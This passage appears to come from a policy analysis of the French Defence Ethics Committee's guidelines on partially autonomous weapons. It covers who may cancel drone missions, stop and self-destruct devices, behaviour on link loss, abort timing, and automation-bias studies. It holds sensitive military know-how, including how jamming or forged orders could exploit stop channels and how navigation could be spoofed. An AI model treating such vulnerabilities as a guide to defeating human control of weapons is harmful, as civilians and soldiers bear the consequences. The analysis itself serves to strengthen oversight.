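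G5 also leaves it unclear whether the drone operator may cancel an attack. The operator may be the first to see the civilians, but may not hold any command. The committee defines delegation as a commander giving part of their authority to a *lower commander*, which does not obviously include a corporal operating drones. The ban on carrying out unlawful orders is a safeguard when a soldier has a rifle, because the soldier can decline to fire, but refusing to act does not stop drones that are already flying and need no further order to attack. The operation order should therefore explicitly permit the operator to cancel.

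There is a good case for making cancellation easier to authorise than a new target, because a new target exposes more people to attack and cancellation usually exposes fewer. G5 treats the two powers alike. The committee could reply that cancellation can also endanger people, since the soldiers at the crossing may face the armoured vehicles alone if the drones leave. That is a reason to think carefully about who may cancel, but it hardly justifies making an operator search for a senior officer while civilians are in the line of fire. Temporarily halting attacks while the drones keep watching would avoid much of the difficulty. G5 does not mention this option, although the doctrine centre's scale provides for links that let command interrupt a mission.

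### Evaluation and the map of responsibilities

The first sentence of G5 requires command to evaluate the consequences of every lethal action by a partially autonomous weapon, but it sets no deadline. If the drones destroy a misclassified vehicle at 7:20 and nobody looks at the result until noon, they could repeat the mistake several times in between.

The wording favours an earlier check, because the sentence about changing targets and cancelling missions begins "In particular", which ties those powers to the duty to evaluate. The powers are only useful while the mission is still running. On this reading, the captain should have someone examine the images from the first attack before the drones make many more, unless the fighting makes that impossible.

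Evaluation may also show that something went wrong. The committee's questions about the Phalanx gun illustrate how hard it can be to find out why. Did the people who chose to use the weapon in that place know that it could make such an error? Did its designers document the risk? Did its use comply with doctrine? Paragraph 109 therefore calls for a map of the people involved and their responsibilities whenever a lethal weapon has decision-making autonomy in critical functions. G11 extends this from the definition and design of the weapon to its qualification and use. For the eight drones, part of the map might look like this:

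| Person or body | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer and procurement agency | Software that cannot take the drones outside their framework |
| Service chief | The decision to bring the drones into service, with a doctrine for their use |
| Brigade commander | Situation assessment and the framework for this mission |
| Captain | Conduct of the mission, alerts, and any changes within delegated powers |
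| Operator | Monitoring and prompt reporting |

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) gives a longer list, which includes annotators (the people who label the data from which software learns) as well as manufacturers, programmers, users, supervisors and decision-makers. Annotators would be relevant here if one of them had labelled photographs of tractors as armoured vehicles.

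The map has a modest legal role, since under the 2021 opinion the map must not prejudge a court's decision. Its main use is practical, because drawing it up before the mission makes people notice any task that nobody has taken on. The table above has such a gap, since it does not show who may cancel the limits.

### Which level of command decides

Paragraph 116 of the 2021 opinion discusses command's control over partially autonomous weapons but leaves open who may change or cancel the mission limits. French command works by *subsidiarity*, which means higher levels leave decisions to the lowest level able to take them. The committee confirmed that this principle applies to partially autonomous weapons, but noted that higher levels want more control because the weapons are technically complex. It concluded that command should keep setting the degree of control for each type of equipment and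 each context, as it does for existing weapons.

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022) describes several levels of command to choose from. The chief of the defence staff commands operations, and a planning centre turns policy into military orders. For each theatre, the chief appoints a force commander, who delegates powers to the tactical level below. The brigade commander and the captain in the example are near the bottom of this structure.

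Digital links make it easier for senior commanders to intervene. The same 2022 opinion notes that the air force had recently shown that people in mainland France could command strikes in Polynesia. The committee worried that officers might use such links to bypass intermediate levels of command. It recommended weighing each case before a higher level intervenes in decisions that belong one or two levels below. This is sensible for drones, because a general watching on a screen may know more than the captain about the wider battle but less about the local situation.

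By 2025 the committee had moved further towards delegation. Its later opinion says that for subsidiarity to prevail, with people deciding at the right level and time, they must report their decisions to the higher authority. It also says that "command and its delegates" should be able to adjust how much certain functions are automated. That opinion covers military artificial intelligence in general and warns against confusing it with autonomous weapons, so it does not formally amend the 2021 guidelines. Still, it follows on from them and is the best evidence that the committee would now answer the question in paragraph 116 by saying that the decision should be delegated and reported.

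France's 27th Mountain Infantry Brigade announced in April 2026 that it would test small units with drones and delegated decision-making authority, according to Defence Blog's *French Army tests drone-armed autonomous combat cells* (2026). If such units later receive partially autonomous weapons, a junior leader could hold powers that G5 assigns simply to "the chain of command".

The opinion allows the brigade commander to keep the power to cancel the drones' mission or to delegate that power to the captain. Delegation need not take the power away from higher levels of command, because soldiers must obey their superiors and a superior can order the captain to stop. This also fits the constitutional principle of free command of the armed forces, which would mean little if only a captain could recall the drones. The sensible arrangement is for every level that supervises the mission to be able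 to cancel it, while only the level that set the framework, or its named delegate, can widen that framework. The guidelines neither prevent nor require this.

### When a new framework is needed within seconds

G7 is hardest to apply when there is almost no time. Suppose the mortar crew will fire once more and drive off in forty seconds. In that time, the alert has to reach an officer, who must understand the situation, consider the farmhouse, and approve a new area and target. Even with the power delegated to the captain, forty seconds may be too short for a real assessment.

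In its report on drones, the Sénat (2026) found that artificial intelligence greatly shortens decision loops and encourages ever more autonomy in weapons. The Defence Ethics Committee cited fast attacks, including hypersonic missiles and swarms of small drones, as reasons for wanting partially autonomous weapons, so it would be strange if its own rule made them useless against such threats.

It does not have to, because many of these threats are predictable. A ship's commander can decide in advance that defensive guns may fire at any missile approaching within a certain distance. The guns then fire within the existing framework, and G7 does not apply. The definition of a partially autonomous weapon allows this, since command may assign tasks "under conditions". The brigade commander could likewise have written a rule at six o'clock that if a mortar fires on the crossing, the drones may attack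 it up to three kilometres beyond the rectangle, except near buildings.

A second method is to prepare a spare framework and leave it inactive. The French text of R7 gives this some support, because it requires command to validate the *use* of a new framework, and the version in the body of the opinion describes that framework as "prévu pour" the weapon, which can mean "intended for" or "planned for" it. The captain would then approve a framework that the brigade commander had already studied, which is faster than writing one. The captain would still have to check that it suited the situation, or the explicit validation would be only a formality.

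If nobody foresaw the target and there is no time to validate a new framework, G7 clearly bars the drones from attacking, and the mortar crew escapes. The rule has still worked, but French lives may be lost as a result, and commanders will be tempted to override the limits, as the committee foresaw.

Commanders can largely avoid the need for new frameworks by making the first one very broad. Instead of a rectangle around the crossing, the brigade commander could authorise attacks on any military vehicle within thirty kilometres. G7 would then hardly ever apply. G6 does not prevent this, because it requires limits without specifying how tight they must be. A better check is the commander's duty to assess the situation before assigning any critical task. An officer can study one crossing and its surroundings for a six-hour mission, but would find it much harder to show that they had seriously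 assessed every farm and road within thirty kilometres.

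## Devices for stopping a weapon, and what it does when contact is lost

In G17 and paragraphs 132 and 133, the committee discusses the equipment a weapon needs to carry out an order to cancel its mission. It wants people to be able to intervene, but it does not insist on emergency deactivation, a mechanism that shuts the weapon down after an incident.

### What is required and what is optional

The French version of the guideline, R17, calls for mechanisms for guaranteeing human control over the weapon's use, "y compris, si c'est opportun, des mécanismes de désactivation d'urgence" (including, if appropriate, emergency deactivation mechanisms). The English version, G17, has "if necessary" where the French has "si c'est opportun".

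Under the English wording, "if necessary", the ministry must require a shutdown mechanism whenever people couldn't keep control of the weapon without one, however inconvenient that is. The French wording, "if appropriate", leaves more room for other considerations, so an official might agree that a shutdown mechanism would improve control and still leave it out because of its weight or cost. But the French wording could also require a shutdown mechanism as a backup when other mechanisms are sufficient, which the English wording would not.

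The Comité d'éthique de la défense uses "opportun" again in paragraph 123, on the questions buyers should ask before acquiring a partially autonomous weapon, where the English version has "should be examined". The word seems to describe something worth doing, not a last resort, so "if appropriate" is the safer translation.

In both French and English, the condition applies only to deactivation, so a weapon with no mechanism for human control fails G17. Simply watching the weapon is not enough, because paragraph 133 is about a person who has to *intervene* to exercise control. This holds even though the French "contrôle" can mean checking as well as control, and the English translates it as "monitoring" in G15, on legality.

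Paragraph 132 contains the committee's reasoning. People supervise the weapon's high-level goals instead of directing each combat action, so they need enough information to follow the mission and step in. A device that would deactivate the weapon after an incident is of major importance, but it is only one solution among several technical and organisational ones. The French and English then differ again, as they do in paragraph 133:

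| Provision | French | English | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| G17, emergency deactivation | "si c'est opportun" (if appropriate) | "if necessary" | Optional in both, under different tests |
| Paragraph 132, deactivation device | "cet éventuel dispositif" (this possible device), to be decided "à chaque fois" (each time) | "Such a device" | Only the French makes clear that a weapon may have no such device |
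| Paragraph 133, ability to intervene | "il faut" (it is necessary) | "should be enabled" | Firmer in French |
| Paragraph 133, list of five means | "pourront notamment" (may in particular) | "means such as" | Examples only, none compulsory |

The opinion requires the ministry to give people the information they need and a way to intervene whenever they have to. The ministry must also decide, on solid grounds, whether each weapon should have a deactivation device. The device itself is optional, as is each of the five means in paragraph 133.

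The opinion does not specify who makes the decision on deactivation or whether the reasons must be written down. American test ranges have stricter rules. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) covers equipment for ending the flight of a vehicle that has become dangerous. The range safety office, rather than the people who want to fly the vehicle, decides whether it needs this equipment. If failing to meet a requirement significantly raises the risk, those people must apply for a waiver, with a written justification and a plan for complying later. The French ministry could copy this by giving the decision on deactivation to someone outside the weapons programme.

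### Self-destruction when the link fails

Paragraph 133 gives each of its five means a single line, without explaining how it works. Engineers who build drones and test rockets have dealt with similar problems for a long time. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness standard for fixed-wing military drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms at take-off, includes rules for the radio link. SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process* applies the American range standard, with minor changes, at a Swedish launch site. Neither standard was written for combat, so they are better guides to what a stop device needs than to how well it would withstand enemy action.

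The committee's first example is a device that makes a weapon self-destruct when it loses contact with command. The simplest version uses a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the device destroys or disables the weapon.

The committee adds that the device must suit the weapon's speed and environment. Speed matters because the weapon keeps moving while the timer runs. In ten seconds, a ground robot at two metres per second covers 20 metres, a drone at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres, and a missile at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres. A shorter timer reduces these distances but makes a brief loss of signal more likely to destroy a working weapon. The environment matters because wreckage that would fall harmlessly into the sea could kill people in a street.

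The American standard for ending a flight covers parachutes and valves that shut down an engine, as well as explosive destruct charges. NATO also defines an "emergency recovery capability", which can mean that the drone follows a pre-programmed course to an unpopulated area and makes a forced landing there.

The device must also work when it is needed. An older American rule for space launches, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95 percent confidence level. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, because a system that is only 99.9 percent reliable has roughly a 5 percent chance of passing that many without a failure. The rule therefore called for a statistical model covering every component. The committee sets no reliability figure for any of its five means.

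Self-destruction is an odd item in a list of ways to help a person intervene, because it happens when nobody can. It carries out a decision that people made before the mission. An enemy can also exploit it. If French drones were set to destroy themselves after a minute without contact, an enemy could destroy them by jamming their communications for a minute.

### Constant communication

A constant radio link makes most kinds of intervention possible, but it doesn't stop the weapon by itself. The link carries commands up to the weapon and status data down to the crew, and one direction can fail without the other. If the downlink fails, the crew can still send a recall but can't see whether it worked. If the uplink fails, the crew may see the weapon approaching a target but be unable to stop it.

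NATO requires the link to a drone to have enough signal for safe operation whichever way the drone is pointing. The crew must get a warning before the drone turns to an angle at which its body blocks the antenna, and switching between radio channels must not create an unsafe situation. The flight manual must give the delay on the link, because an abort order that arrives two seconds late may be useless.

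A drone that communicates constantly can give away its position. The doctrine centre accepts that a semi-autonomous system may deliberately stop communicating, either for stealth or when it moves into a different environment, such as when an underwater drone dives. An enemy can also cut off communication by jamming, at a time it chooses.

One partial solution is a drone that receives signals but does not transmit. Command could recall it without exposing it, although nobody would know immediately whether the recall had arrived. This would not work under jamming, which blocks reception.

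Satellite links can reach a drone beyond the horizon, but they carry a risk of losing sovereign control over the weapon's use, which the committee wants buyers to examine (paragraph 123). If a recall order passes through another country's satellites, France can stop its own weapon only while that country keeps the service running.

### Location tracking

Tracking doesn't stop a weapon either, but without it, whoever orders an abort is guessing. American launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) required a tracking system that gave position and status data to the crew who decided whether to end a flight. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) likewise describes tracking and telemetry as one of the two major parts of a flight safety system, alongside termination.

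The committee lists only geographical tracking. Position alone would show command that a drone was over a village, but not that it had selected a target there. Command would have to learn that from the information that paragraph 132 requires.

A drone typically works out its position from satellite navigation and reports it over the downlink, so command loses track of it when the link fails. After ten minutes without contact, a drone flying at 50 metres per second could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last reported position. An enemy can also transmit false navigation signals, which may cause the drone to leave its permitted area while still reporting a position inside it.

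The English and French versions of the opinion differ on this kind of failure. One of the questions in Appendix 5 for the legal review of a new weapon is whether it needs procedures for working in a degraded state. The English version gives "loss of tracking signal" as an example, while the French refers to a weapon "sans signal de géopositionnement" (without a positioning signal). Losing the tracking signal means that command does not know where the weapon is, whereas without a positioning signal the weapon's own software has no reliable position to compare with the limits of the mission. The second failure is more dangerous in a weapon that can attack without further orders, and a reader of only the English version could overlook it.

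### Abort and recall

The fourth means, a device that interrupts the manoeuvre in progress, is the closest to what most people would expect of a stop function. The French text gives the example "rappel à la base" (recall to base), which implies an order from command, whereas the English "return to base" could also describe something the drone does automatically.

Engineers can make a drone stoppable in two ways. One is a recovery command to the flight computer, after which the drone flies home or circles without attacking. This preserves an expensive aircraft and endangers few people, but it works only if the computer, engine and controls all work. The other is separate equipment that ends the flight even if the main computer has failed. The Range Commanders Council allows a recovery command to supplement a termination system but not to replace it, and sets detailed requirements for the termination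 system's own receiver and batteries.

The committee does not ask for this kind of independence. It should matter a great deal for partially autonomous weapons, because paragraph 118 allows software that changes its own rules during a mission. If the abort order has to pass through that software, a single fault could both cause a bad attack and prevent the operator from stopping it.

NATO requires safety-critical controls on the ground to allow a rapid and precise reaction. If the crew uses drop-down menus, any control they may need immediately must be at the first level, and the design must guard against someone pressing it by accident.

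### Orders confirmed by two different means

The last item in paragraph 133 is an organisational measure in which an order is confirmed by two different means, such as a data message and a voice call. This protects against forged orders and simple mistakes, but it takes time and fails if either channel is down.

Suppose each of two independent channels works 90 percent of the time. An order that needs both gets through 81 percent of the time, while an order that can use either gets through 99 percent of the time. Security runs the other way. If an enemy has a 1 percent chance of forging a message on each channel, the chance of forging both is 1 in 10,000, but the chance of forging at least one is about 1 in 50. (Real channels are seldom independent, because one jammer or one broken satellite can affect both.)

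The committee does not specify which orders need this confirmation. Requiring it makes good sense for an order to attack or to widen the employment framework, because a false message could kill people. For an order to hold fire, accepting either channel would be better, since a false message does less harm and a delay can do more. Self-destruction also stops a weapon, but it is irreversible, so there is a good case for requiring both channels before command destroys a drone by radio.

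### Protecting the stop channel from an enemy

The Defence Ethics Committee warned in paragraph 94 that attackers could take control of a weapon or alter its targeting functions, and that this would be easier if no human had final control over opening fire. Human control is therefore partly a defence against hackers, but the channel used to stop a weapon also gives them another way to attack it. An enemy who could imitate French command might send drones home just before an assault, or blow them up.

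Encryption and authentication make this harder, but if the codes on the drone and at the control station get out of sync, the drone will reject a genuine order to stop. Fixed frequencies are also a weakness, because an enemy would know which ones to jam. American test ranges commonly use 421, 425 and 428 megahertz for flight termination, which is sensible there because everyone on a range has to coordinate.

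Certification under the NATO standard does not cover weapons release, flight that the crew can't predict, or the security of the command link against deliberate interference. DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety authority, lists link security among the omissions that can affect flight safety. The current version of the standard is NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019), and GlobalSpec's published scope for the accompanying code also excludes link security. NATO expects national authorities to deal with these subjects through other approvals, so a French buyer would have to check that somebody had done so.

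### The doctrine centre's rule for link loss

Under the doctrine centre's definition, a semi-autonomous system that unintentionally loses contact must keep strictly to the last mission framework it received from command, which may include returning or waiting for the link to come back.

This is less cautious than it sounds, because in the French text the wait begins "dès l'accomplissement de la mission" (as soon as the mission is complete). A drone with permission to attack could go on attacking until its mission ended and only then wait. The English wording is ambiguous, because "after completion of the mission" could refer to when the drone waits or to when the link is restored.

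The rule is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 133, because a drone can't both finish its last mission and destroy itself when it loses contact. The two are compatible only if command makes self-destruction part of the mission framework, for example as the final step when a drone can neither return nor stay within its limits. If the manufacturer instead builds in a timer that overrides the framework, self-destruction will always take precedence over the mission. A crew planning a silent mission would have to switch the timer off or set it to start only after the planned silence ends.

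NATO also requires every drone to have an approved strategy for link loss in its flight manual, including an automatic attempt to reconnect within a short time. The crew must get a clear audible and visual alarm when they lose the link completely. Neither paragraph 133 nor the doctrine centre's rule mentions reconnecting, though it is the obvious thing to try before more drastic measures.

Appendix 5 includes a question for the legal reviewers about how the system should behave if it loses communication with its operators or with the chain of command "in the broad sense". The last phrase covers cases such as the captain in the river crossing example keeping contact with the drones but losing contact with the brigade. The drones would then have no link failure to react to, even though there might be nobody within reach who has the authority to set a new framework.

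### An armed drone that loses contact

The right behaviour depends heavily on where the drone is. For example, a drone might carry two missiles and have permission to attack rocket launchers in a coastal district until three in the afternoon. At two o'clock it loses its link in both directions, and the crew can't tell whether the cause is jamming, a fault or enemy fire. In the table, "stand by" means the drone circles and holds its fire at once, which is stricter than the doctrine centre's rule.

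| Behaviour | Over open sea | Over a town | Near friendly troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Little danger until it reaches the coast, after which its attacks rest on an ageing assessment | It may attack a launcher after civilians have gathered beside it, and nobody can call it off | It may support troops under attack, or hit troops who have moved since the last update |
| Return | Usually safe if it has enough fuel and a reliable position | Takes the missiles away from civilians | Avoids a mistaken attack but withdraws support; friendly air defences need to recognise it |
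| Stand by | Gives the link time to recover at little risk | Avoids an attack, but a crash or a hit from enemy fire would endanger people below | Keeps support close, though the drone can't use its missiles until contact returns |
| Self-destruct | Endangers few people if no ships are near, and keeps the technology from the enemy | Drops wreckage and perhaps live explosives on the town | May injure the troops, and lets an enemy remove their support by jamming |

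A drone that loses contact over the sea should wait a few minutes and then return to base. If it can't make the journey, self-destruction is a reasonable last resort. Over a town, self-destruction is usually the worst choice short of a mistaken attack. The drone should hold its fire and leave, then try to reconnect over empty ground.

The choice is harder when a drone loses contact near friendly troops. Holding fire is the best default, because command can't warn the drone that a patrol has crossed the road. But a commander who expects jamming might reasonably decide beforehand that the drone should keep defending a fixed position, within a narrow area that no French soldier will enter. Under the doctrine centre's rule, that decision would be part of the last framework, so command would have made the choice even though it could no longer change it.

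Each of these answers requires a map, a reliable position and a sequence of steps that suits the place, so none works as a single built-in reaction. If the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the drone may be unable to tell whether it is over the town or the sea. The software should then fall back on the behaviour that does least harm if the position is wrong, which would normally mean locking the missiles and not detonating anything. Separating the weapons from the flight controls makes this possible, because the drone can then lock its missiles and keep flying.

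### How late command must be able to cancel

The question in Appendix 5 about how reversible a mission should be needs a separate answer for each weapon. For the armed drone, the stages might be these:

1. *On the way to the district:* a recall costs fuel and time.
2. *Searching for launchers:* command can recall the drone, or leave it searching with its missiles locked.
3. *Target selected, missile still on board:* an order to hold fire prevents the attack if it arrives before release.
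4. *Missile in flight:* recalling the drone no longer helps. A missile fired from nine kilometres away at 300 metres per second takes 30 seconds to arrive, and command can use that time only if the missile itself can receive an order.
5. *Last seconds:* an order may arrive too late, or turn the missile towards something worse than its target.

A useful answer would state the last time or distance before impact at which command can cancel the attack, and which equipment the order depends on. A vague answer such as "command can cancel at any time" would be false for most weapons. A useful answer would also cover link loss, because even if command can normally cancel a drone's attack up to the moment of release, it can no longer do so once the drone loses contact. Legal reviewers who consider the questions on reversibility and communication separately could approve a drone because of an abort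 function that is useless under jamming.

Appendix 5 also includes the question of what the system must do when there is uncertainty about hitting the target or about collateral damage. This question deserves more attention in a discussion of stopping, because a rule to hold fire in case of doubt works without a communications link. But the rule depends on the software detecting the doubt, and a program that classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle with high confidence will not hold fire.

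How much of the available time a person could use is a separate problem. The committee asks its reversibility question when the ministry is buying the weapon. This is the right time to ask, because adding an independent receiver to a missile already in service is rarely cheap.

### Weapons that nobody can recall after launch

The definition of partially autonomous weapons in paragraph 52 does not require that humans be able to retake control, so a weapon that nobody can recall may still count as partially autonomous. The safeguards the definition does require can be design features instead of a radio link. A press report reposted by SDQuébec (2021) instead described partially autonomous weapons as allowing humans to retake control as a last resort, unlike fully autonomous ones.

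In a note at the end of the doctrine centre's definitions, the ethics committee observes that a weapon the International Committee of the Red Cross calls autonomous could count as "semi-autonomous" *without communication links*, a step below full autonomy.

On the other side, the safeguards must prevent command from giving up situation assessment and reporting, and both become difficult when a weapon is out of contact for hours and may never return. Principle P6 protects partially autonomous weapons from future bans only if the role of human command is preserved, and the French text adds "en tout état de cause" (in any event), which the English omits. One could argue that "in any event" includes loss of contact. G17 supports the same view, since it calls for mechanisms to guarantee human control over the weapon's *use*, which continues after launch.

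If a drone searches a populated district for six hours, a single bus carrying civilians into the area could make the assessment command made that morning wrong. The committee could again reply that command exercised its control when it set the task, but that control would have relied on the earlier assessment.

The opinion does not specify how long command may rely on one assessment, but its requirements suggest that the harder a weapon is to recall, the smaller its area and the shorter its mission should be, so that the assessment stays valid until the end. G6 already requires a time limit for every mission. If engineers build that limit into the weapon, so that a clock locks the missiles at a set time whatever the software has found, the weapon has a stop that needs no radio and that no enemy can jam. This stop would not protect civilians who arrive before the limit expires.

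## Whether a person can intervene in time

Unlike a clock that locks a drone's missiles at noon, a recall or abort order works only if someone notices a problem, decides to act and sends the order before the weapon does something irreversible. In paragraphs 96 to 101 of its opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee explained why people who supervise partially autonomous weapons may fail to intervene in time.

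### How automation weakens human control

To illustrate the committee's account, suppose that by ten o'clock the eight drones at the river crossing have classified thirty vehicles, all correctly, and their operator has had nothing to do but watch.

Automation can weaken the habits soldiers normally rely on to catch errors, and it lets their attention wander. The committee feared a "legitimization risk", in which people come to trust the machine blindly and stop questioning what it suggests. For example, an operator who starts a shift by comparing every classification with the image may feel four hours later that a glance is enough.

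The committee also describes an addiction to automation, which can leave operators unwilling to take control or unsure that they could cope with a very complex situation. An operator who gets too little information can't tell what the drones are about to do, while one who gets too much may miss the one image that matters among hundreds. Confirmation bias (giving more weight to what one expects) and attention tunnelling (focusing on one thing and missing the rest) make misunderstandings more likely. People also gradually drop out of the process as reactions get faster.

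These problems can reinforce each other. An operator who trusts the drones looks at fewer images, knows less when something goes wrong, and so has good reason to hesitate before overruling them.

Paragraphs 97 and 98 add the moral concern that soldiers who have no part in some decisions may feel less involved in opening fire, which could lead to detachment and a loss of humanity in combat. The body of the French opinion includes this "distanciation" (distancing) in R4, the recommendation on assessing risks to human control, but the French summary and the English G4 leave it out. The omission makes little practical difference, because paragraph 123 in both languages lists distancing among the risks to consider during procurement.

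G4 calls for a systematic assessment of weakened human control during research, design, development and use. It is right to include use, because blind trust grows with experience with a weapon and may not appear in a week-long trial. But G4 sets no measure or threshold. The ministry could supply both by inserting occasional false classifications into exercises and recording how many the operators catch, and how quickly.

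### People as the last resort

Paragraph 101 also warns designers not to treat people as the last resort whenever the automated functions "don't know what to do". Some decisions remain with humans, who must be capable of making them.

This warning is sensible because a machine that hands over whatever it can't handle will pass on the hardest cases, often at the worst moment, to somebody who has been idle. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on moral responsibility, shows how little time such a handover can leave. Participants watched 40-second videos of drone flights. A sound signalled that the human overseer had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of the actions on offer or reject them all. In the final trial, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible.

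The experimenters did this deliberately so that everyone would experience at least one bad outcome. A real weapon could put its operator in the same position by handing over control too late. The operator would then formally be in control, and investigators might well start by examining the operator's choice, even though no choice could have prevented the accident.

The press report therefore put the emphasis in the wrong place when it described partially autonomous weapons as ones that humans can retake control of as a last resort. A stop button is always a last resort, and it's fine to have one, but it would be a mistake to rely on it for cases the designers could have handled, for instance by making the drone hold fire when it can't identify a vehicle.

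### The case for speed, and the risk of escalation

The committee wanted partially autonomous weapons partly because people react slowly. In paragraph 78, it describes combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the OODA loop), and says that completing the cycle faster than the enemy is a key factor in success. Missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound were expected to be mature by 2030. A swarm of small armed drones could present more targets than the crew defending a base could handle. Some computer attacks happen almost instantly, and objects in space move at several kilometres per second.

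The committee acknowledges in paragraph 101 that the speed that makes these weapons attractive also pushes people out of the process, but it does not say how to balance speed against human involvement. Its examples strongly support automatic defence against a fast incoming threat. They give much weaker support for removing people from a six-hour search for lorries, where taking half a minute to check an image would usually do little harm. An enemy with faster weapons could make that delay dangerous, but command should have to show this for the particular mission.

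Speed can also make a conflict harder to contain. Both versions of paragraph 96 warn of a rise to extremes. The French phrase, "montée aux extrêmes", is the usual one for Clausewitz's idea that each side in a war drives the other to greater violence. In paragraph 99, the English translation is milder than the original. After discussing a possible loss of control, the French continues "un risque d'escalade technique existe alors dans le combat" (a risk of technical escalation then exists in combat), while the English says that a risk of "excessive use of technology in warfare" could also arise.

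An army can correct its own excessive use of technology, but escalation also involves an opponent. If the French navy and an opposing navy let their drones return fire automatically, one mistaken shot could start an exchange before anyone on either side had read the first alert, and a French stop order would halt only the French drones. "Escalade technique" could also mean that each side answers the other's automation with more of its own, which would leave people on both sides less time to intervene. The English version lists "risks of escalation" in its summary but omits the link with loss of control.

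### How far away a stop order still works

Simple arithmetic shows when a person can still stop an attack. If a weapon is moving towards its target at speed *v*, the last distance *d* at which a stop order works is:

*d* = *v* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect)

Suppose the operator takes three seconds to notice the mistake and four to decide, the order takes one second to arrive, and the weapon takes two more to turn away. The total is ten seconds. The table also shows what happens if the process takes half or twice as long.

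| Weapon | Speed | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 28 m/s | 140 m | 280 m | 560 m |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 1.5 km | 3 km | 6 km |
| Missile at about Mach 5 | 1,700 m/s | 8.5 km | 17 km | 34 km |

A loitering munition that flies at 28 metres per second and selects a lorry one kilometre away needs about 36 seconds to reach it. If stopping the munition takes about 10 seconds, the operator has 26 seconds to spare. If it selects the lorry at 250 metres, it arrives in nine seconds and the stop order comes too late, even though the operator and the radio perform as well as before. Engineers can make a weapon easier to stop without changing the abort device, by making the weapon report its target earlier or approach more slowly.

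For a drone that carries missiles, the useful comparison is usually between the ten seconds and the time left before it releases one.

The formula is also too optimistic when one person supervises several weapons, because simultaneous target selections can overwhelm the operator even when each weapon is slow. Suppose all eight drones select targets at once, and the operator needs seven seconds to examine each one. The order to the last drone takes effect after 59 seconds, when that drone has flown about 1.65 kilometres. A single command to stop all eight would still take effect after ten seconds, as long as the operator quickly realises that something is wrong with the group.

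### Why ships rely on limits set beforehand

Close-in ship defence is the clearest case in which nobody can approve each shot. If a gun had a range of two kilometres, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second would cross that range in under seven seconds, and one travelling at 1,700 metres per second would cross it in about 1.2 seconds. A person who needed ten seconds to approve a shot would do so after the missile had hit the ship.

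The American Phalanx gun avoids this delay by firing without waiting for a person. The Defence Ethics Committee groups it with the Russian AK-630, the Goalkeeper and the land-based Centurion, and notes that such systems work within a "pre-determined and limited framework". People have to decide beforehand whether to switch the gun on, which directions and speeds count as threatening, and how to keep friendly aircraft away.

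Such limits work fairly well at sea, where few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship, but they would protect people much less near a busy airport. Supervision is still useful with these limits in place. If the gun destroys a friendly aircraft, the operator may have had no chance to save it, but could still switch the gun off before a second aircraft arrives.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

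An operator who believes the machine is right is unlikely to intervene, even with time to do so. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for it in *What is Human in Judgment?*, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then recommended an answer that might be wrong, and participants could change theirs.

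In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with an AI adviser, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets switched in 8.3 percent of trials and the public in 18.2 percent.

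Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make unjustified distrust far more common than blind trust. That figure is doubtful. It covers people who kept their first answer, and the number of trials suggests that it includes many whose answer the AI had simply confirmed. (Five easier rounds for 236 cadets, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, should give about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the study counts 516.)

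People did far worse in two simulations of drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in all such cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed it in 67.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing.

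The gap between the two studies probably depends a lot on whether people could check the machine's claims. In the easier rounds at West Point, the evidence was in front of them, but in the drone simulation it had disappeared, so they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the machine's confident claim. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a French operator would defer to a machine. They are better evidence that a person who can't verify a machine's claim is a weak safeguard.

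Expertise and motivation also affect how readily people defer to a machine. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their jobs. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned a robot's moral judgement, and none mentioned following it blindly. But soldiers who reject a computer's moral judgement may still accept its factual output, such as the classification of a vehicle as armoured.

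None of these experiments reproduces the hardest part of supervising a partially autonomous weapon, which is that it may attack unless somebody stops it. In the aircraft and drone-strike experiments, people had to answer, so they had to pay at least some attention. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because no system has prompted them. They also cite earlier research in which people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better targeting software could therefore reduce mistakes while making operators less likely to catch those that remain.

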